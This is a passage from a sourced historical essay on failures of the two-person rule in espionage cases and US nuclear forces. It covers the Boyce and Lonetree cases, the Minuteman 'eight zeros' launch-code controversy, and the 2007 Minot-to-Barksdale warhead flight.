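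At TRW, an inspector came close to catching Boyce. The government supplied cipher cards up to five months ahead, and Boyce had been opening the envelopes, photographing the cards and resealing the plastic with an iron or glue. During one of the two government inspections he remembered, the inspector picked up an envelope in which Boyce had put the cards back upside down. The inspector looked puzzled, then complained about some other missing item. The upside-down cards were a sign of tampering, but he was working through a checklist and did not follow up.

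Boyce, who was arrested in 1977 (Batvinis, 2015, *Christopher Boyce*), said his co-workers never suspected him. He thought espionage arrests happen mainly when beginners blunder, and he called himself and Lee amateurs.

### Moscow: two guards and a retracted confession

The Moscow embassy had a two-person rule. At least two Marines normally patrolled at a time, under what the Los Angeles Times' *Two Suspected of Letting KGB Agents Into Embassy* called a "buddy system". The rule kept any single guard from admitting an outsider but, as the newspaper pointed out, could not stop two guards who worked together. The Marines were also strictly forbidden to fraternize with local people.

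Sergeant Clayton Lonetree broke that ban. According to *Caught in a Honeypot* (2014), published by ADST, an association that collects diplomats' recollections, he met Violetta Seina at the Marine Corps Ball in November 1985. She was an embassy translator working for the KGB, and she introduced him to her "Uncle Sasha", a KGB officer named Aleksey Yefimov, who recruited him. Lonetree later moved to the embassy in Vienna, where he turned himself in to American officials in December 1986.

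The case at first concerned what Lonetree had told the Soviets. It became much more serious in March 1987, when Corporal Arnold Bracy, who had served with him in Moscow, signed a statement admitting that he had helped Lonetree let Soviet agents into secure parts of the embassy. According to *Moonlighting in Moscow?*, a press report from that spring, the Marine Corps alleged that the two had done this at night on "numerous" occasions and given the agents access to cipher equipment, and that Lonetree had paid Bracy about $1,000. Investigators suspected that the two, whose tours had overlapped for nearly eight months, had arranged to stand watch together.

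*Time* later reported that Bracy's confession had convinced almost the entire government. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "the worst spy case of the century". The government decided to replace all 28 Marines in Moscow and, according to *The Marine Spy Scandal*, to have State Department security officials accompany the new guards on their rounds.

The evidence for the break-ins then did not hold up. Bracy retracted his statement and said investigators had coerced him, and his lawyer blamed improper use of polygraph tests (Christian Science Monitor, *Marines drop charges against Bracy for lack of evidence*). In May 1987 the commanding general at Quantico, the Marine base in charge of the case, dropped 11 of the 24 charges against Lonetree, including the charge that he had let Soviet agents in (Moore, 1987, *Marine Ex-Guard at Embassy To Be Tried for Espionage*). The next month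 the general dismissed the espionage case against Bracy. The prosecutor had found "not sufficient evidence to corroborate" Bracy's statement (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Bracy had spent three months in confinement, and he later received an honorable discharge.

One guard's espionage remains established. In August 1987 a court-martial convicted Lonetree of espionage and 12 related counts and sentenced him to 30 years. The most serious charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Embassy Guard Who Spied for Soviets Is Freed*, were that he gave the KGB the identities of CIA agents and the floor plans of the embassies in Moscow and Vienna. After several sentence reductions he served nine years, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Honeytrap That Ensnared One Marine in a Sexpionage Case* (2022). A second guard on patrol gives little protection against this kind of espionage, because a guard can learn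 names and floor plans on the job and pass them on while off duty.

After the trial, investigators questioned Lonetree for a month. The Los Angeles Times' *Officials Doubt Lonetree Let Soviets Into Embassy* (1987), an Associated Press report based on unnamed Pentagon officials, said they increasingly doubted that Soviet agents had ever entered the embassy. Lonetree admitted passing information but consistently denied letting anyone in, and polygraph tests and psychological reviews seemed to support him. The polygraph result is weak evidence, especially in a case where a defense lawyer blamed polygraph testing for a false confession. The lack of corroboration for the break-ins is more persuasive, because investigators had every incentive to find some. The officials had not reached a final conclusion, though, so the break-ins remain unproven and are probably imaginary.

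The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the Navy's investigation in 1988 and called it professional and thorough. It also noted that investigators had to work backward from Lonetree's confession and spent enormous effort on statements that Marines later withdrew. The Office was judging the investigators' work, so its praise doesn't support the allegation against Bracy.

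The same auditors found that two-thirds of the Marine detachment at one high-threat post were violating the fraternization ban, apparently as late as April 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Marines Called Lax in Reporting Potential Spying*. When most guards are hiding the same offense, guards paired under the buddy system have a reason not to report each other's contacts. A foreign service can exploit this even if the two guards are not conspiring. It can compromise one and count on the other to keep quiet about the relationship, though not about a stranger in the code room.

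### Alone, among friends, or together

Johnson's thefts seem the easiest for a second person to have prevented. Even an inattentive partner would have noticed the vault standing open or Johnson driving away for 40 minutes. At TRW, a suitable partner would have been harder to find, because everyone cleared for the vault, and the manager who should have corrected them, belonged to a group that had agreed to ignore the rules. An outsider with a clearance and no interest in the group would have been more useful. After the Moscow scandal, State Department officers were meant to fill that role by joining the Marines' patrols. They answered to a different department and had not shared the Marines' off-duty life.

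In Moscow, collusion would also have taken more work than Johnson's scheme or Boyce's. Lonetree would have had to recruit Bracy, get onto the same watches and trust him to stay silent afterwards. That doesn't make collusion impossible, and spies do find partners, as Walker did when he recruited Whitworth. But the embassy case isn't evidence that two guards defeated a two-person rule, though people who remember only the headlines of early 1987 may cite it that way.

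The allegation was hard to settle because a two-person rule relies on each guard to witness the other's conduct. With both guards under suspicion, the government had no trustworthy witness and had to rely on confessions and any traces of a break-in. A log of door openings that neither guard could alter would have given investigators something to check Bracy's statement against.

Senator William Cohen, who had heard Boyce testify in 1985, told a 1990 hearing that the country seemed able to detect spies when a relative turned them in, when they surrendered, or when a Soviet defector named them. His remarks appear in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *S. 2726 to Improve U.S. Counterintelligence Measures* (1991). Johnson's wife, Nosenko and Lonetree's surrender in Vienna all fit his description. The pattern is partly due to which cases become public, since a would-be thief who gives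 up because a colleague is always in the room never comes before a court or a Senate committee.

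## Were the Minuteman launch codes really eight zeros?

The vaults at Orly and TRW were weak because the people who ran them were careless, but in the best-known story about the Minuteman missile, a military command left a lock open on purpose. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s who later became a nuclear security researcher, wrote in 2004 that the code protecting the missiles was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code.

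The documents mostly support Blair's account. In 1973 the eight code wheels on the panel that unlocked the missiles were normally set to zero, and until 1977 a crew needed no code from outside its launch center. It is less certain that the zeros were the code itself. The popular claim that the practice lasted 15 or 20 years is probably wrong.

### What the code was for

Each launch center was primarily responsible for ten missiles, and five centers made up a squadron of 50 missiles. The two officers on duty kept the launch keys in a red box with two combination locks, one for each officer, so neither could take them out alone. Once the crew had enabled the missiles, its key turn counted as one launch vote, and a launch normally required two votes.

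If everything a crew needed was inside the center, four officers in two centers could have launched as many as 50 missiles without an order. Two officers could even have been enough. Blair (2008) pointed out in *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer*, a letter on an arms control blog, that one center's vote is enough in some circumstances, such as when that center is the only one to survive an attack or when the other crews fail to block the launch.

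The timer on a single vote gave the other crews a chance to block the launch. The minimum was not always 30 minutes. The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required at least six hours on one Minuteman control system. A rogue crew acting alone would have needed eight colleagues in four other centers to do nothing for that long.

This safeguard was probably weaker in the missile's first years. Mitch Cannon, a retired Air Force chief master sergeant, writes in *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (2016) that a center could see the status of only its own ten missiles until the Air Force refitted the centers in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

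An outside code guards against several crews acting together, which neither keys nor votes can prevent. No number of crews can launch without the headquarters that holds the code. The force grew to 1,000 missiles in the 1960s, which implies about 100 centers and 200 officers on duty underground at any time. Each squadron had five centers, which can form ten pairs, so across 20 squadrons about 200 pairs of crews could have cast two votes. Any one pair was very unlikely to conspire, but little would have stopped them except their own character and the program that screened them.

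Launch orders also carried authentication codes, which protected honest crews from forged orders but would not have stopped a crew that meant to launch without an order. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), which also draws on Cannon, reports an old crew maxim that if the site's cook delivered a valid order along with lunch, the crew should act on it.

An outside code also helps against intruders. Blair and Brewer (1977), in *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs*, complained that the United States had a clear strategy for nuclear threats from other states but no doctrine for preventing nuclear terrorism. An armed group that seized a launch center might force both officers to turn their keys, but it could not force them to reveal a code they did not know.

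### The claim and the denial

Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, described a conversation with Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. McNamara said he had personally made sure the Minuteman force got special locks, which he considered essential to preventing an unauthorized launch. Blair told him that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, had installed the locks but quietly set them all to zeros. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". In Blair's account, SAC worried less about an unauthorized launch than about the locks interfering with an authorized one.

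The story spread widely only in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee then asked the Air Force whether it was true. The magazine Foreign Policy reported the answer in January 2014. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the Air Force replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. (Blair quotes a slightly broader version, "enable or launch".)

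Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), a popular retelling, gives more of the Air Force's reply. The Air Force said that a missile must first be enabled and then, in a separate process, receive a launch command from two separate centers, using codes that the centers do not store. This may well describe the current system accurately, but the dispute was about the years before 1977.

Readers had reason to be wary of Blair because he had founded Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, and had written the 2004 column largely from memory. But his reply to the Air Force, Blair (2015), quotes documents and gives page numbers.

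### What the manuals contain

The earliest of these documents is the Minuteman technical manual as it stood in June 1973, during Blair's service. The enable panel had eight thumbwheels for entering a code, and the manual specified that "under normal conditions" they would be set at 00000000. By itself that is weak evidence, because people often leave a combination lock at zero between uses and the phrase "normal conditions" allows for a real code in wartime.

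The launch checklist makes that innocent reading hard to accept. In its fifth step, a crew member moved the enable switch to "enable", and the checklist never mentioned an unlock code. Blair says he and thousands of other former crew members can attest that the wheels stayed at zero throughout the firing sequence.

The revised manual of March 1978 suggests that SAC had not kept the code procedure somewhere else, such as in classified war orders, because the manual included the step once crews had a code to enter. By then the normal setting was P7 repeated six times, and the checklist had a new step, 16A, in which a crew member inserted an unlock code before turning the switch.

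The strongest document is SAC's official history for 1977, since declassified. It describes a program called Rivet Save, which required SAC to eliminate each center's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from the center. SAC would then install a remodeled panel that could enable a missile only after the crew received an unlock code in the launch order. SAC's historians had no stake in an argument that became public decades later, and SAC would not have needed to eliminate a capability its crews did not have.

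In *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert*, Maggelet (2019) objects that the Minuteman panel has only six code wheels, so nobody could have dialed eight zeros. He worked on permissive action links for the US Air Force in Europe during the Cold War, but does not claim to have served on a Minuteman crew. The 1978 setting of six P7s would fill six wheels, so he is probably describing the panel that replaced the one Blair used. He also notes that a launch takes four officers in two separate centers. That is generally correct, but Blair's complaint was that those officers could launch without anyone else.

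### Were the zeros the code?

Blair also makes a stronger claim, on thinner evidence, that the zeros were themselves the code and that the missiles would have rejected a launch command if the wheels had shown anything else. In the passage he quotes from the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code for enable command" available to the panel that transmitted commands, which suggests that the code was stored inside the equipment. SAC's history also suggests this, because SAC could remove a stored code from a center but could not make its crews forget eight zeros.

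Later descriptions are also consistent with this. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, a history of a later upgrade to the launch centers, enabling a missile requires both an unlock code from the launch order and a secure code held in the panel. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* describes a decoder inside each missile that held the missile's own code. Crews tested the decoder daily with a different code so that the missile could not arm by accident.

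The most likely reading is that the enable command had a secret part, stored in a sealed panel, and a part that the crew set on the wheels. Before 1977 the crew's part was zeros. In that case the Air Force's sentence could be literally true, because the missile was checking for something other than eight zeros, and Blair would also be right that the crew only had to set zeros. No published document seems to settle the point, but it makes little difference to security, because a stored code adds little protection if anyone at the panel can release it by turning a switch.

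One detail of Blair's account has less support than the rest. He wrote in 2004 and 2015 that the launch checklist told crews to double-check that the wheels were all at zero, but the checklist step he quotes does not include this. Crews did check the panel at other times. In a first-person account published by the National Park Service, which preserves a former Minuteman site, the incoming crew checked the switches on the launch and enable panels at the start of its shift. Blair may have been thinking of that check, or of one in a part of the checklist he did not quote.

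### How long the zeros lasted

Popular retellings exaggerated how long the practice lasted. Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos* (2013) put it at two decades. It also applied the practice to "all 50" missiles, but 50 missiles made up only one squadron, a twentieth of the force. Another article on Damn Interesting says the zeros were used for 17 years, from the beginning. The first Minuteman went on alert in October 1962, so a practice that ended in 1977 could have lasted 15 years at most.

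If Cannon's description of the early centers is right, the zeros were in use for less than 15 years. The original enable panel had ten toggle switches, one for each missile, instead of code wheels. It sent every missile a steady tone that kept it in a safe condition, and a crew began a launch by using the switches to stop the tone. The panel with code wheels came with the refit of the late 1960s and early 1970s, so the zeros probably lasted less than ten years, and only a few years in some centers.

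The earlier period was no safer. Launch panels then used no code, so SAC could not have set one to zeros, and headquarters had nothing to withhold from a crew. The dates also complicate McNamara's part in the story. He left the Pentagon early in 1968, when the refit was at most just beginning, so the locks he remembered ordering may have reached most centers after he had gone.

### Why the panel was not a permissive action link

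Blair's column was subtitled "The Case of the Missing 'Permissive Action Links'", and most retellings use the same term. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher at AT&T who had studied these locks, thought the term was wrong. In *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004), a message to a cryptography mailing list, he explained that a permissive action link (PAL) is part of the weapon itself and lies inside its tamper-resistant barrier, so it still protects a bomb that someone has carried away. The Minuteman panel belonged to what he called a "use control" system, which regulates the missile. It could prevent a launch, but it did not protect a warhead that a thief had detached.

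The two devices also had different purposes. According to Bellovin, the United States wanted PALs mainly because allies had physical possession of some of its weapons, and others were so close to the front in West Germany that an invading army might overrun them or a desperate junior officer might fire one without permission. The concern was not about American officers in missile centers.

The scope of President Kennedy's June 1962 directive on PALs weakens the popular claim that SAC defied him. As Commonplace Facts itself describes it, the directive covered US nuclear weapons in Europe, and the Minuteman centers were in the United States. If SAC went against anyone's wishes, they were McNamara's, and the evidence for them is Blair's report of one conversation some 40 years later.

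The motive Blair attributed to SAC is better supported. Bellovin wrote that the zeros did not particularly surprise him, because the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure would prevent it from using its weapons in a war. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar quoted by Commonplace Facts, judged Blair correct about "the major historical narrative", in which SAC generally resisted technical safeguards, fearing they would get in the way. Lewis had published Blair's 2008 letter on his own blog, so he was sympathetic to Blair, but Bellovin found the story plausible even while correcting Blair.

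### Why SAC changed the panel in 1977

SAC changed the panel as part of Rivet Save, a plan to save money on crews. In the early years both officers in a launch center had to stay awake. According to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, each site therefore had two crews, which usually alternated in 12-hour shifts for three days, one underground and the other resting above. Rivet Save eliminated the second crew. Nuclear Companion reports that the program cut the number of crew members by a third, shortened the tour from 36 hours to 24, and let one officer sleep inside the center. The National Park Service dates the change to a single 24-hour shift to July 1977.

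The new code was introduced because the new shifts would leave one officer awake alone beside the launch equipment for hours while the other slept. The keys were still too far apart for one person to turn both, but SAC evidently did not want to rely on that alone, since its history presents the new panel as a way to prevent an unauthorized launch "while one crewmember slept".

According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the rule, and the Air Force had knowingly ignored it. If so, for some years a launch center may have had neither two alert officers nor a code that its crew couldn't access. SAC introduced such a code only when it officially stopped requiring both officers to stay awake.

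Blair's campaign probably did not cause the change, although his column gives that impression. According to SAC's history, the reason was crew sleep, and Blair accepted that explanation in 2015. After he left the Air Force in 1974, he pressed the service by letter and then through Congress to guard against terrorists seizing a launch center, and his 1977 article with Brewer recommended activating the locks. Bellovin also took the change to be a response to that article, but new panels and a new shift system for 1,000 missiles must have taken considerable planning, so the program was probably well under way when the article appeared. Blair's earlier letters may have helped.

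SAC's choice to rely on a code held elsewhere instead of a second waking officer was sensible for the threat it had in mind. A tired officer can lose concentration and a friendly one can be persuaded, but neither weakness lets a crew launch without the code. However, a second waking officer might also catch a colleague misreading a message, meddling with code equipment or opening the blast door to the wrong person, which the code cannot do.

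Requiring both officers to be awake at the riskier moments restored some of the lost protection. The 1996 US Air Force rules also required an escort for anyone entering a center who knew the current code values, since that visitor could bring back the codes Rivet Save had removed. In his 2008 letter, Blair still called it "dubious judgment" to relax the two-person rule for economic reasons, and wrote that the officer on watch sometimes fell asleep too.

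### Who holds the code

The 1977 panel required someone outside the launch center to take part in a launch, but that person need not be the president. Blair says the military holds all the codes that authenticate launch orders and unlock missiles, and that the president's own codes are neither necessary nor sufficient to enable the missiles. An officer quoted by Wiese says instead that the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, which took over SAC's nuclear role, give the president and the crews the codes needed to enable and launch a missile. Both could be partly right if the president's codes prove who is giving the order and the crews receive the unlock codes separately, but neither man gives enough detail to be sure.

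In Blair's account, the military spread the codes among many commanders so that an attack on the main headquarters could not leave the missiles locked. This addresses SAC's old objection to the lock. Delay was never a large problem under the 1977 design, because the unlock code arrives in the launch order itself, which Blair says is about as long as a tweet. However, every additional command post with a code is another place from which someone could send a valid-looking order without the president's approval. The crews could not detect this, since the order would authenticate and the code would work. Preventing it depends on how strictly each command post applies a two-person rule to its own codes.

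## When did missile and bomber units set the two-person rule aside?

SAC chose equipment that let its crews launch quickly, and units in the field made similar choices. The recorded cases involve a missile base during the Cuban crisis of 1962, launch crews on routine shifts, and a bomber base where airmen mistakenly sent six nuclear warheads across the country in 2007. Only the officers at the missile base had an emergency as a reason. The other lapses grew out of habit. In 2007 the teams had the required number of people, but nobody looked at the weapons.

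### The first Minuteman missiles, October 1962

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was the first Minuteman base. *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell, 2021), a study by the missile wing's historian, describes a plan for 150 missiles in 15 groups of ten, called flights, each with its own control center. When the Cuban missile crisis began in mid-October 1962, Boeing's technicians had not finished testing the wing's first flight, Alpha.

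General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, ordered the wing commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch Alpha's missiles anyway. Andrus's airmen had to "kluge the system", according to *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022). They put the first missile on alert on the afternoon of 27 October, and the next day Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered his missiles out of Cuba.

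Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gave a more troubling account at a conference shortly before publishing *The Limits of Safety*, his book on nuclear accidents (dated 1993 in Krepon 2010). *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, Connor's press report of the talk, reports that Sagan had found evidence that officers at Malmstrom "jerry-rigged" their missiles so that they could launch them immediately and independently. Sagan also said that someone altered the evidence during a later investigation to hide the officers' actions from higher authorities.

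The headline's claim that the officers bypassed President Kennedy is misleading. Minuteman launch panels of the time apparently needed no outside code, so crews at a finished base could also have launched without Washington. But at a finished base, a crew in another launch center had to supply the second launch vote, and other crews could block an unauthorized launch. Alpha's center was probably the only one working, so no other crew could vote or block a launch. If so, the airmen had to get around the second vote, and two officers in one room could then have launched on their own. Neither Connor nor Hallsell's 2022 article describes the modification or any safeguard that replaced the second crew.

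Sagan and Hallsell also disagree about who was responsible. In Connor's report, officers gave themselves the ability to launch, while in Hallsell's article the order came from Power, the head of SAC. Both could be right if Power demanded a result and left the method to the base, and a local commander might well have wanted to hide the method afterwards. It seems well established that the wing improvised, since an official historian who regards the episode as a success agrees with a critic on this point. Sagan is the only source for the claim that evidence was altered.

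Andrus was unapologetic. He said he had been in SAC long enough to believe that "the weapon system had not yet been invented that professional Airmen could not outsmart". That confidence helps in a war, but it is a problem for safeguards built into equipment, because the people they restrain know the equipment best.

Blair quotes a warning from a 1962 Minuteman crew checklist, revised that December, that a certain alarm meant about half the conditions for a launch had already been met. One more error or malfunction could then start a countdown. The crew could prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, Blair writes, SAC's only remaining idea was for a security team to park a truck on the silo lid and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile. A second officer could catch an error but could do little about a malfunction.

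SAC headquarters also improvised. Connor reports Sagan's finding that it secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of ten missiles set aside for tests over the Pacific, then went ahead with the tenth's planned test launch from California. Sagan said nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack.

### Missile crews on ordinary shifts

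According to Blair, sleeping on duty before 1977 was only one of "innumerable" field procedures that broke the rules and that the Air Force tolerated. A 1977 rule change let one officer nap but still required both to be awake whenever the launch center's blast door was open.

Two crews broke even that rule in 2013. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, which drew on Associated Press reporting, launch officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota deliberately left the door open in April while one of them slept. Officers at Malmstrom did the same in May. The Air Force administratively punished both members of each crew.

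An intruder who came through the open door would have found one officer awake and one asleep. To launch a missile, the intruder would still have needed an unlock code held elsewhere and a second crew's vote, but neither safeguard would have prevented the intruder from tampering with equipment or taking documents.

In another lapse, an officer went on duty at Malmstrom in 2009 without certification to handle emergency war orders, according to Mother Jones' timeline of nuclear mishaps, *That Time We Almost Nuked North Carolina* (2014). Both officers must authenticate a launch order, so when one is unqualified, the crew may have only one person able to judge whether the order is genuine, even though it still has two people to turn the keys.

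In October 2010 a computer failure cut crews off from 50 Minuteman missiles, the number in a squadron, for more than an hour. This was a common-cause failure, because a single fault left every crew unable to block a rogue launch vote. The danger was probably smaller than that suggests, since the crews presumably could not launch the missiles either.

These lapses came after the Air Force had tightened its inspections in response to a series of failures that included the 2007 flight from Minot. A general in charge of its nuclear forces later said the inspection program, which began in October 2008, was "as much punishment as it was rigor". Even so, in February 2010 the Air Force decertified a nuclear munitions crew at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico for failing safety inspections.

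### Six warheads from Minot to Barksdale

In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews removed the nuclear warheads at Minot, and B-52 bombers carried the missiles south, six on a pylon under each wing. The Air Force called this a tactical ferry. It had chosen planes over trucks because flying would take eight months instead of 24 and save $1.6 million.

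On 30 August a B-52 left Minot with six unarmed missiles under one wing and six armed ones under the other. Each warhead had a yield of up to ten Hiroshima bombs, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force failure to maintain nuclear weapons accountability*. The Washington Post, cited by the Center, described the flight as the first such flight over the United States in nearly 40 years without special high-level authorization.

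Air Combat Command, which then ran the bomber force, ordered an inquiry the next day. The resulting report, Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (2007), is the fullest account and draws on interviews with more than 70 witnesses. The Defense Science Board, a group of independent advisers to the Pentagon, conducted a second inquiry under Larry Welch, a retired general. Its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) lists four checks of the missiles' payload that should have taken place at Minot. Raaberg also counted a fifth, by the control room that authorized the move.

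| Who had to check | What the procedure required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Team opening the shelter | Verify the payload of every missile before any other work | Did not verify the armed pylon |
| Tow driver | Verify the payload before hooking up the trailer | Towed the pylon without verifying it |
| Munitions control room | Confirm the pylon's status before allowing it to move | Gave permission without looking it up |
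| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the payload on accepting the missiles | Did not follow the procedure |
| Bomber's radar navigator | Verify all 12 missiles | Looked at one missile, on the unarmed pylon |

The error began in the schedule. Maintenance staff at Minot replaced one of the two planned pylons with one whose parts were closer to expiring. They prepared the replacement for the flight and left the warheads in the original. But the slides that supervisors used as a working schedule at their meetings didn't show the change. A very junior airman produced the slides, the supervisors came to the meetings with blank notebooks, and those who signed the weekly schedule had not read all of it. Raaberg wrote that "they all assumed the other was doing their job".

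On the morning of 29 August, a handling team went to fetch the two pylons. The two-person rule required at least two people to enter each shelter together, and they then had to check every missile. The payload check only required shining a flashlight through a small window in the missile and reading a label.

The team opened the shelter, which held five pylons, at 8:49 and towed out the armed one at 9:12. The Defense Science Board estimated that a proper check took about 45 minutes, so the team could hardly have done one. A team member whose name the Air Force withheld, apparently the driver, said he saw nobody with a flashlight or a checklist. He asked whether the pylon was "good to go", was told it was, and hooked it up. The man in charge testified that he had told others to do the check. One of them, who was new to the job, denied this, and Raaberg believed the denial.

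The rule had put enough people in the shelter that several of them could have noticed the mistake. The unarmed pylon carried two paper signs marking it for the ferry flight, and the armed one carried none. Security cameras recorded the difference as the pylons left the storage area. Raaberg called the team's failure to see it "simply baffling".

The mistake is easier to understand given how the signs worked. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, Minot had once used orange cones and multiple placards to tell the missiles apart, but by 2007 it was using only a sheet of office paper. The Defense Science Board found no written directive that described the marking in detail. The sheet also marked the harmless missiles, so a missing sign was the only warning of danger, and people who expected a harmless load had no reason to check for one.

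One person objected while the team was at work. The chief of the maintenance bay learned by telephone which pylon the team was collecting, and she told the assistant supervisor of the handling section that it had not been through her shop and was not ready. He checked a schedule, did not find the pylon on it, and called the team. A team member told him he had the wrong schedule. He then checked a different schedule and notes on a whiteboard, which both listed the pylon for transport, and took no further action.

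The schedule and the whiteboard matched because both came from the same faulty slides. The bay chief knew independently of them what her shop had worked on. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move if the assistant supervisor had called her back as he had promised.

The control room also had independent information from its tracking software, which listed the pylon as armed and still did after the flight. The controller testified that he had not been trained to look up the status of ferry pylons, and his supervisor admitted never teaching controllers to do this.

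The bomber's crew had the last chance to catch the mistake. Air Combat Command had required crew members with current nuclear qualifications, but Barksdale sent two without them. It also flew with the minimum crew, which left out a second weapons-qualified navigator who could have checked the missiles too. The one navigator who did the check said that crews learned to look at only a sample of the missiles. Some colleagues confirmed that this had become a habit in the squadron, but most witnesses said that even a sample should have included missiles on both pylons.

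After the landing, Barksdale's ground crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. By then 36 hours had passed, according to PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007).

For most of that time the two-person rule probably did not protect the warheads. The Air Force applied its nuclear procedures only to weapons it knew were nuclear, and everyone outside the storage area treated these missiles as unarmed. The tow crews left both trailers in front of the bomber. Nobody had reason to treat the spot as a no-lone zone, so an airman could have stood alone beside six warheads without knowingly breaking a rule.

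### Discipline or decline?

The two inquiries agreed on the events but disagreed about how far up the causes went. Raaberg blamed "a breakdown in training, discipline, supervision and leadership" in the two bomb wings and the units below them. His review of inspections at Minot since 1996 found no trend that would have predicted the failure. The wing had passed six of its nuclear safety inspections and failed one, in 2003.

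Raaberg did find one warning. On 25 June 2007, a two-person handling crew at Minot failed a surprise test on opening a shelter and checking the missiles in it. Nine weeks later, the sergeant on that crew held the same position on the team that collected the armed pylon. Raaberg called it the "only sliver" of a trend. But it was the same failure in the same job, which suggests that inspectors could detect the problem but that a failed test did not keep someone out of the shelters for long.

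The Defense Science Board found that people at the bomber bases had gradually changed procedures to save time, without approval from above the wing, and that several levels of inspection had missed the changes. Teams had begun towing the trailers while others were still supposed to be checking the missiles. Some airmen thought that the instruction to "verify" a payload did not require them to look at it.

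The most important change was that the Air Force stopped having airmen compare serial numbers and sign a form whenever bomber weapons passed from one team to the next. It did so on the grounds that these weapons moved only within the base, but kept the procedure for missile warheads, which travel by road to the silos. Under the old system, each team would have had to check the serial numbers of six armed missiles against a list of unarmed ones. Under the new system, each team was expected to check the weapons on its own, with no form to show the next team if it had skipped the check.

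The Board tied these changes to a loss of attention after the Cold War. The Air Force had abolished SAC in 1992 and scattered its missiles, bombers and tankers among commands with other priorities. Raaberg's own evidence from Barksdale supports this explanation better than it supports his verdict. The B-52 school there had cut its classroom teaching on nuclear operations to a three-hour computer course. The bomber's instructor pilot, a recent honors graduate of the Air Force's weapons school, had never touched a real nuclear weapon. Inspectors had failed Barksdale in 2005, partly for letting crew members without reliability certification handle nuclear code documents.

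Raaberg was right that individuals skipped steps they knew about. One driver admitted the check was required and said he had been sure his load was harmless. But punishing him would not restore the signatures, the cones or the second navigator, any one of which would have made the mistake much harder to make.

The Air Force removed Minot's wing and maintenance commanders, who had both been in their posts only since June, and an operations commander at Barksdale. In March 2008 the Pentagon discovered another failure to account for nuclear weapons or components, from late 2006. According to The Black Vault's *Bent Spear*, a page on a website that collects government documents, these and other incidents led the Air Force's civilian head and its top general to resign in June 2008. In October the Air Force announced a new Global Strike Command to take charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles.

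The Board recommended bringing back serial-number checks and signatures at every change of custody, and storing armed missiles apart from unarmed ones. Raaberg also wanted separate storage, along with a standard placard that "shouts" to everyone nearby and would be hard to remove without a work order. Separate storage seems the strongest of these measures because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention on the day. A team that goes to the wrong building is more likely to notice than a team that takes the wrong pylon from the right one. Raaberg noted that SAC had regularly stored armed and unarmed missiles together, so the practice didn't come from post-Cold War neglect.

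### What still held

The Air Force responded to the alarm over the flight by saying that its other safeguards had worked. According to Raaberg, the crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, and the radar navigator never applied electrical power to them. US Strategic Command confirmed that nobody had compromised the missiles' codes. In an emergency, the crew could have dropped the missiles to lighten the aircraft, and they would have fallen unarmed.

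That is a good reason not to fear a nuclear explosion, but it offers little reassurance about theft or loss. A locked warhead still contains nuclear material, and for a day and a half the Air Force did not know where six warheads were. If the crew had dropped them, nobody would have known at first to look for nuclear weapons on the ground.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of US nuclear policy, says nuclear weapons systems are built so that several things must go wrong before an accidental launch or explosion. In most past incidents only one or two did, so many were not very dangerous in themselves. But the group also says that failures are routine, and that each one leaves fewer working safeguards to deal with the next.

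### Counting Dull Swords

The Air Force's incident reports give some idea of how routine such violations were. Blair drew attention to a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 "Dull Sword" incidents between 2009 and 2013, or about 300 a year. Dull Sword is the Air Force's lowest category of nuclear incident. The incidents ranged from mechanical faults in weapons and handling equipment to security lapses and breaches of weapon safety rules, some of them intentional.

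The list is good evidence that breaches continued after the 2008 reforms and that some people broke the rules knowingly. It is much weaker evidence of how safe the weapons were. A broken piece of handling equipment and a deliberate violation each count as one incident, so the total does not show how often anyone broke the two-person rule. Calculating a rate would require the number of shifts, inspections and weapon movements in those years. A higher count could also be a good sign, because a unit that has begun to take reporting seriously will report more incidents.

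Comparing counts from different sources is harder still, because definitions vary. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) defines "Bent Spear" as damage to a weapon that poses no risk to the public. The Black Vault files the Minot flight as a Bent Spear, though no weapon was damaged. Definitions of "Broken Arrow", the term for the worst accidents, also vary. One widely used archive includes the theft or loss of a weapon, which others put in a separate category, "Empty Quiver".

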